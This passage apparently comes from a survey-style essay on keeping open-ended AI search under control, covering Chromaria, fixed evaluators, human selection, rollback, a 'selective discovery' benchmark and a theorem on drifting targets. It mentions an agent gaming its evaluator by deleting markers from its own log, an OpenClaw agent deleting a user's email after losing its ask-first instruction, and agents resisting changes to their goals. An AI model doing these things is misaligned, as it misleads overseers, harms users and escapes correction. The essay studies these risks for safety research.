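Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested how the strictness of a criterion for reproduction affects variety. Their simulated world, Chromaria, contains creatures with coloured bodies that move about and try to plant themselves. A creature may reproduce only if its colours match the ground where it plants, and its body then becomes part of the ground for later creatures. They varied how close the match had to be, and in ten control runs they let every creature reproduce whatever it did. Each of the 50 runs lasted 350,000 reproductions. To measure variety, they divided the possible colour mixtures into 216 bins and counted how many the population ever filled.

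| Criterion | Match required | Average bins filled, out of 216 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 51 | Very little change |
| Moderate | 87.5% | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| Forgiving | 75% | 216 | Widest range of behaviour |
| None | – | 216 | Early chaos, then no change |

The strict rule produced less than a third of the variety that the moderate one allowed. But removing the rule did not maximise discovery. In every control run, the creatures eventually lost even the ability to ask to plant, and the world stopped changing. Under a rule of any strictness, their success at planting roughly doubled over the run.

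This is useful evidence about drift, because a behaviour decayed once selection stopped requiring it, and even a lenient requirement preserved it. It is less useful for judging how much safety rules would limit discovery. Planting also kept the world changing, so a rule that protected planting was bound to help discovery, whereas a rule against harming people might not. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) also found that open-ended evolution depended on an explicit behavioural condition for reproduction, but that condition had nothing to do with safety either.

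In another experiment the criterion did reduce novelty. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) describes a search for varied house designs. Pure novelty search found more novel houses than versions that imposed a minimum quality, but the average quality of its population fell to 0.033 and stayed low. Changing the minimum made little difference, whereas in Chromaria the strictness of the criterion mattered a great deal. A designer would therefore have to measure how much a constraint reduces novelty in their own system rather than rely on results from another.

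### An evaluator out of the system's reach

A designer can put the scoring, or the whole outer loop that decides what to keep, where the system cannot edit it. This keeps the explicit incentive fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. There is a little evidence that this need not slow discovery. In the small *Hyperagents* trial, agents that could rewrite the rule for choosing parents did no better than agents that kept the human-written rule.

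The evaluator is only as reliable as the evidence it receives, so an agent could earn a perfect score by removing the markers from its own log. To prevent this, the outer loop would have to record tool use itself instead of relying on a log that the agent's program writes.

A written instruction is an even weaker safeguard if the system condenses or rewrites the text containing it. Sheth and colleagues cite an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the text and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. The agent's goal may not have changed, but a confirmation step built into the mail system would have remained in place.

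An evaluator that never changes may also become useless as the system moves into areas its designers did not foresee. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose overseers that adapt, perhaps by evolving alongside the system they watch. But an evolving overseer can drift too, and if it and the system learn from each other, they could drift together while continuing to agree. It seems safer to let people revise the evaluator from time to time while denying the system any access to it, though this relies on people noticing when a revision is due.

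### Selection by people, and by models of people

People can also steer a search without setting a fixed score or target, by choosing which results it breeds from. Ecoffet and colleagues cite 2014 experiments in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley combined human selection with novelty search. Human input made the search more efficient, which suggests that control doesn't always slow discovery. The experiments did not test whether human input also made the products safer, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing this next.

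The main difficulty is the number of candidates a person would have to review. FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to evolve computer code, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. At ten seconds per candidate, a person would need about 2,800 hours to review them all, or 16 months of full-time work. If an automatic monitor sent only the most worrying 1 per cent to a person, the review would take 28 hours, but the person would never see a harmful candidate that the monitor missed.

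People are also a less steady reference than they appear. Sheth and colleagues warn that people's values may adapt to a system after prolonged exposure to its products. A judge who has spent months looking at slightly worse products may come to accept them. In the anchor model described earlier, the system would then be pulling on its own reference point.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences and using it to guide the search. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses an existing language model instead. An agent training on a large set of possible tasks can waste time on trivial variations, because it may make measurable progress on all of them. OMNI gives the language model the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to identify others that a person would find interesting. The agent then practises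 tasks that are both interesting and learnable. In simulated worlds, this worked better than choosing tasks by learning progress alone.

The language model's parameters stay fixed, so its general standard for what is interesting does too, even though its choices depend on what the agent has already learned. But an interesting task can be harmful, and a new way to break into a computer may be very interesting. A designer could also ask the model whether a task is harmful, but that would turn OMNI into a different and largely untested safeguard. Sheth and colleagues add that such models may be misaligned with human values. A long search would also tend to find tasks that the model overrates.

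### Going back to an earlier version

When a check fails, the owner can discard the current version and restart from an archived one. This keeps a set of past states fixed rather than a standard. The approach suits agents made of code and text, which are easy to store and restore exactly. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* proposes something similar for societies of agents.

Knowing how far back to go is difficult. Suppose a flaw appears in one version, every later version inherits it, and each flawed version has a 20 per cent chance of failing the check. On average, the check first catches the flaw in the fifth flawed version, so going back one step will usually restore another flawed one. Going back ten versions reaches a sound one about 89 per cent of the time, and going back 20 about 99 per cent. But each extra step discards more of what the system has learned, unless someone can separate the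 discoveries from the flaw.

Restarting also leaves the cause of the drift in place. Suppose the check catches 90 per cent of flawed versions and passes every sound one. If half of all new versions are flawed, about 9 per cent of those that pass will be flawed. If the incentives make 95 per cent of new versions flawed, about two-thirds of those that pass will be flawed. An owner who keeps restarting until something passes is selecting for flaws that the check misses. A better response to repeated failures would be to change the incentives.

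An archive also cannot undo what a system has already done in the world. Restoring the OpenClaw agent's files would not have brought back the deleted email, and other agents may already have copied a drifted agent's text before it is restored.

### Filling some niches and never others

Researchers need a common test to measure how well these controls work. Ecoffet and colleagues propose one called "selective discovery", based on the innovation engine, a 2015 system by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune that uses MAP-Elites to evolve images. Each niche, or type of candidate, is a kind of object that an image-recognition network can identify, and an image's score in that niche is the network's confidence that the image shows that object.

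In the benchmark, the search receives a list of wanted niches, such as musical instruments, and a list of unwanted ones, such as weapons. The designer controls which niches the search favours for reproduction. The search succeeds if it scores highly in every wanted niche without ever finding a high-scoring image for an unwanted one. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may help to use semantic relationships between niches, for example by breeding less from images that resemble weapons.

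They also suggest a simpler version for novelty search, which is to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

Both versions are hard because of the word "ever". For a search that tests a million candidates to have a 95 per cent chance of no violations, the risk per candidate can be only about one in 20 million. The search therefore has to predict what a candidate will do before trying it, while still looking for candidates unlike any it has tried. Avoiding a niche may also block the route to others. On Picbreeder, for example, a search that had to avoid alien faces might never have found the car. Running the same search with and without the unwanted list would show how many wanted niches it misses because of the prohibition, a kind of measurement that the debate over control and creativity lacks.

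It is unclear whether anyone has run the benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues reported no results for it, and Sheth and colleagues mentioned none six years later when they called for safety benchmarks for open-ended systems. Even a good result would show only that designers can steer a search away from dangers they can list, not that the agents the search produces keep their goals.

Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a more direct test of control, in which a learned controller would receive an exact statement of the ideal objective and choose the explicit incentives for an open-ended search. Researchers would then measure how well the resulting agents served the ideal objective. The experiment sets aside the problem of putting human wishes into code. If the controller still failed, even a perfect statement of those wishes would not be enough to steer that search.

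### Following a target that moves slowly

People need to revise each of these controls occasionally, and the system has to keep up with the changes. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010) give a partial answer to how fast it can do so. In *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, they proved that under certain conditions an evolving population can keep up with a moving target indefinitely, as long as the target moves slowly enough.

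In their model, an organism is a function that responds to each circumstance with +1 or −1, for instance by making a protein or not making it. An ideal function gives the best response in every circumstance. If the two disagree in a share e of circumstances, the organism's performance is

performance = 1 − 2e,

which is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. In each generation, the process produces variants of the current function and tests them on a random sample of circumstances. It keeps one that does clearly better or, if there is none, one that does about as well.

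The theorem requires that whenever the current function is not yet close to the ideal, at least one available variant improves performance by at least 1/b, where b is a number that depends on the problem and the accuracy wanted. Kanade and colleagues then allow the ideal to change in up to

1/(16b)

of circumstances per generation. Within 16b generations, the population comes within a chosen margin ε of perfect performance. In any later generation, it is within that margin with probability at least 1 − ε.

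If b is 100, a gain of 0.01 is always available, and the target may change in one circumstance in 1,600 per generation. Such a change lowers performance by at most 0.00125, an eighth of the available gain, so the population can improve faster than the target moves. Over 1,600 generations, these changes could add up to a complete reversal of the target, and the population would still follow it. The theorem therefore shows only that the population follows the target, whether or not the target is a good one.

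People might be able to update a learning system's values without losing control of them if they limit the size of each update and give the system time to catch up. The anchor model also suggests this. A steadily moving reference has the same effect as a steady push, so the value v follows the reference at a constant distance. The slower the reference moves, the smaller this distance is.

The theorem does not cover language models. It applies to functions with two possible outputs and a known ideal, and it assumes that circumstances always come from the same distribution, whereas an open-ended system keeps encountering new ones. Nobody has shown that a language model always has a slightly better variant within reach, and language models usually learn by gradient descent anyway. The population in the theorem also cannot resist a change of target, but an agent that protects its utility function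 might.

The theorem's guarantee also requires a lot of feedback, about 20 million sampled circumstances per generation when b is 100, ε is 0.05 and each generation has 100 variants. This is a worst-case bound and a real system might need far less, but people could not supply nearly that many judgements about values. They would have to rely on a model of their preferences, with the weaknesses already described.

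### When the anchor holds a mistake

A perfect anchor would preserve the values of whoever set it, including the mistaken ones. If the rulers of an earlier century could have fixed the values of every later institution, those values might well have included the acceptance of slavery. Ecoffet and colleagues have a similar worry about binding agents tightly to the incentives that produced them.

The objection justifies letting people revise an anchor, but not removing it, because a system without one might drift away from sound values as well as mistaken ones. Limiting the rate of revision avoids both extremes, but it also means that errors persist longer after everyone has recognised them. If a value is wrong by 1 on the scale of the earlier model and people may move the anchor by only 0.001 per step, the correction takes at least 1,000 steps. An owner could reduce the harm from this delay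 by allowing people to halt a harmful activity immediately, while keeping the limit on new goals. Somebody would still have to decide who may revise the values, which no technical control can settle.

### Safety first, or safety alongside

Ecoffet and colleagues compare controlling open-ended search to organising science. In one society, researchers study whatever they like and share everything, which produces rapid progress and perhaps new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, and progress suffers badly. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know how to get most of the benefits with little of the risk.

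Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, whose library of skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This is consistent with a trade-off but doesn't establish one, because the developers may have neglected security. Nor do constraints always reduce novelty, since Chromaria's worlds without a criterion stagnated. A trade-off probably appears once a constraint is strict enough, as it did in Chromaria at 95 per cent.

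Because they think these risks differ from those of ordinary AI systems, Sheth and colleagues want safety research to come before large-scale deployment. They would let designers of art and games explore more freely than designers of drugs or robots, and they want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. They answer three objections:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. They reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run.
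- Open-ended search can make other AI systems safer by finding their weaknesses. They accept this, but say that the same search can also produce failures that are harder to predict.
- Safety measures may be ineffective, or may cost more in lost discoveries than they are worth. They reply that studying the risks early could prevent both accidents and clumsy regulation afterwards.

Hughes and colleagues are more enthusiastic about open-ended systems, which they consider essential for superhuman intelligence. They want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. They also think the two aims overlap. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they cannot supervise it, and by the definition of open-endedness it is no longer open-ended for them. But keeping a system understandable does not ensure that it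 has good values. Hughes and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

Jeff Clune co-wrote the paper by Ecoffet and colleagues on the dangers of open-ended search, and he also helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine and run it under safety precautions. Experiments like that produce evidence about drift that nobody could get by waiting. But precautions that suit a coding agent in a sandbox may not be enough for an agent with access to people's email.

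The two camps are closer than the title of Sheth and colleagues' paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, suggests. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* summarizes the paper's core message as the need for safety research to "advance alongside capabilities", which is almost what Hughes and colleagues propose. Hughes and colleagues also say that people should not try to build a powerful system with unsolved safety problems. The practical disagreement is over how much assurance to demand before an experiment becomes a product, and neither paper proposes a threshold.
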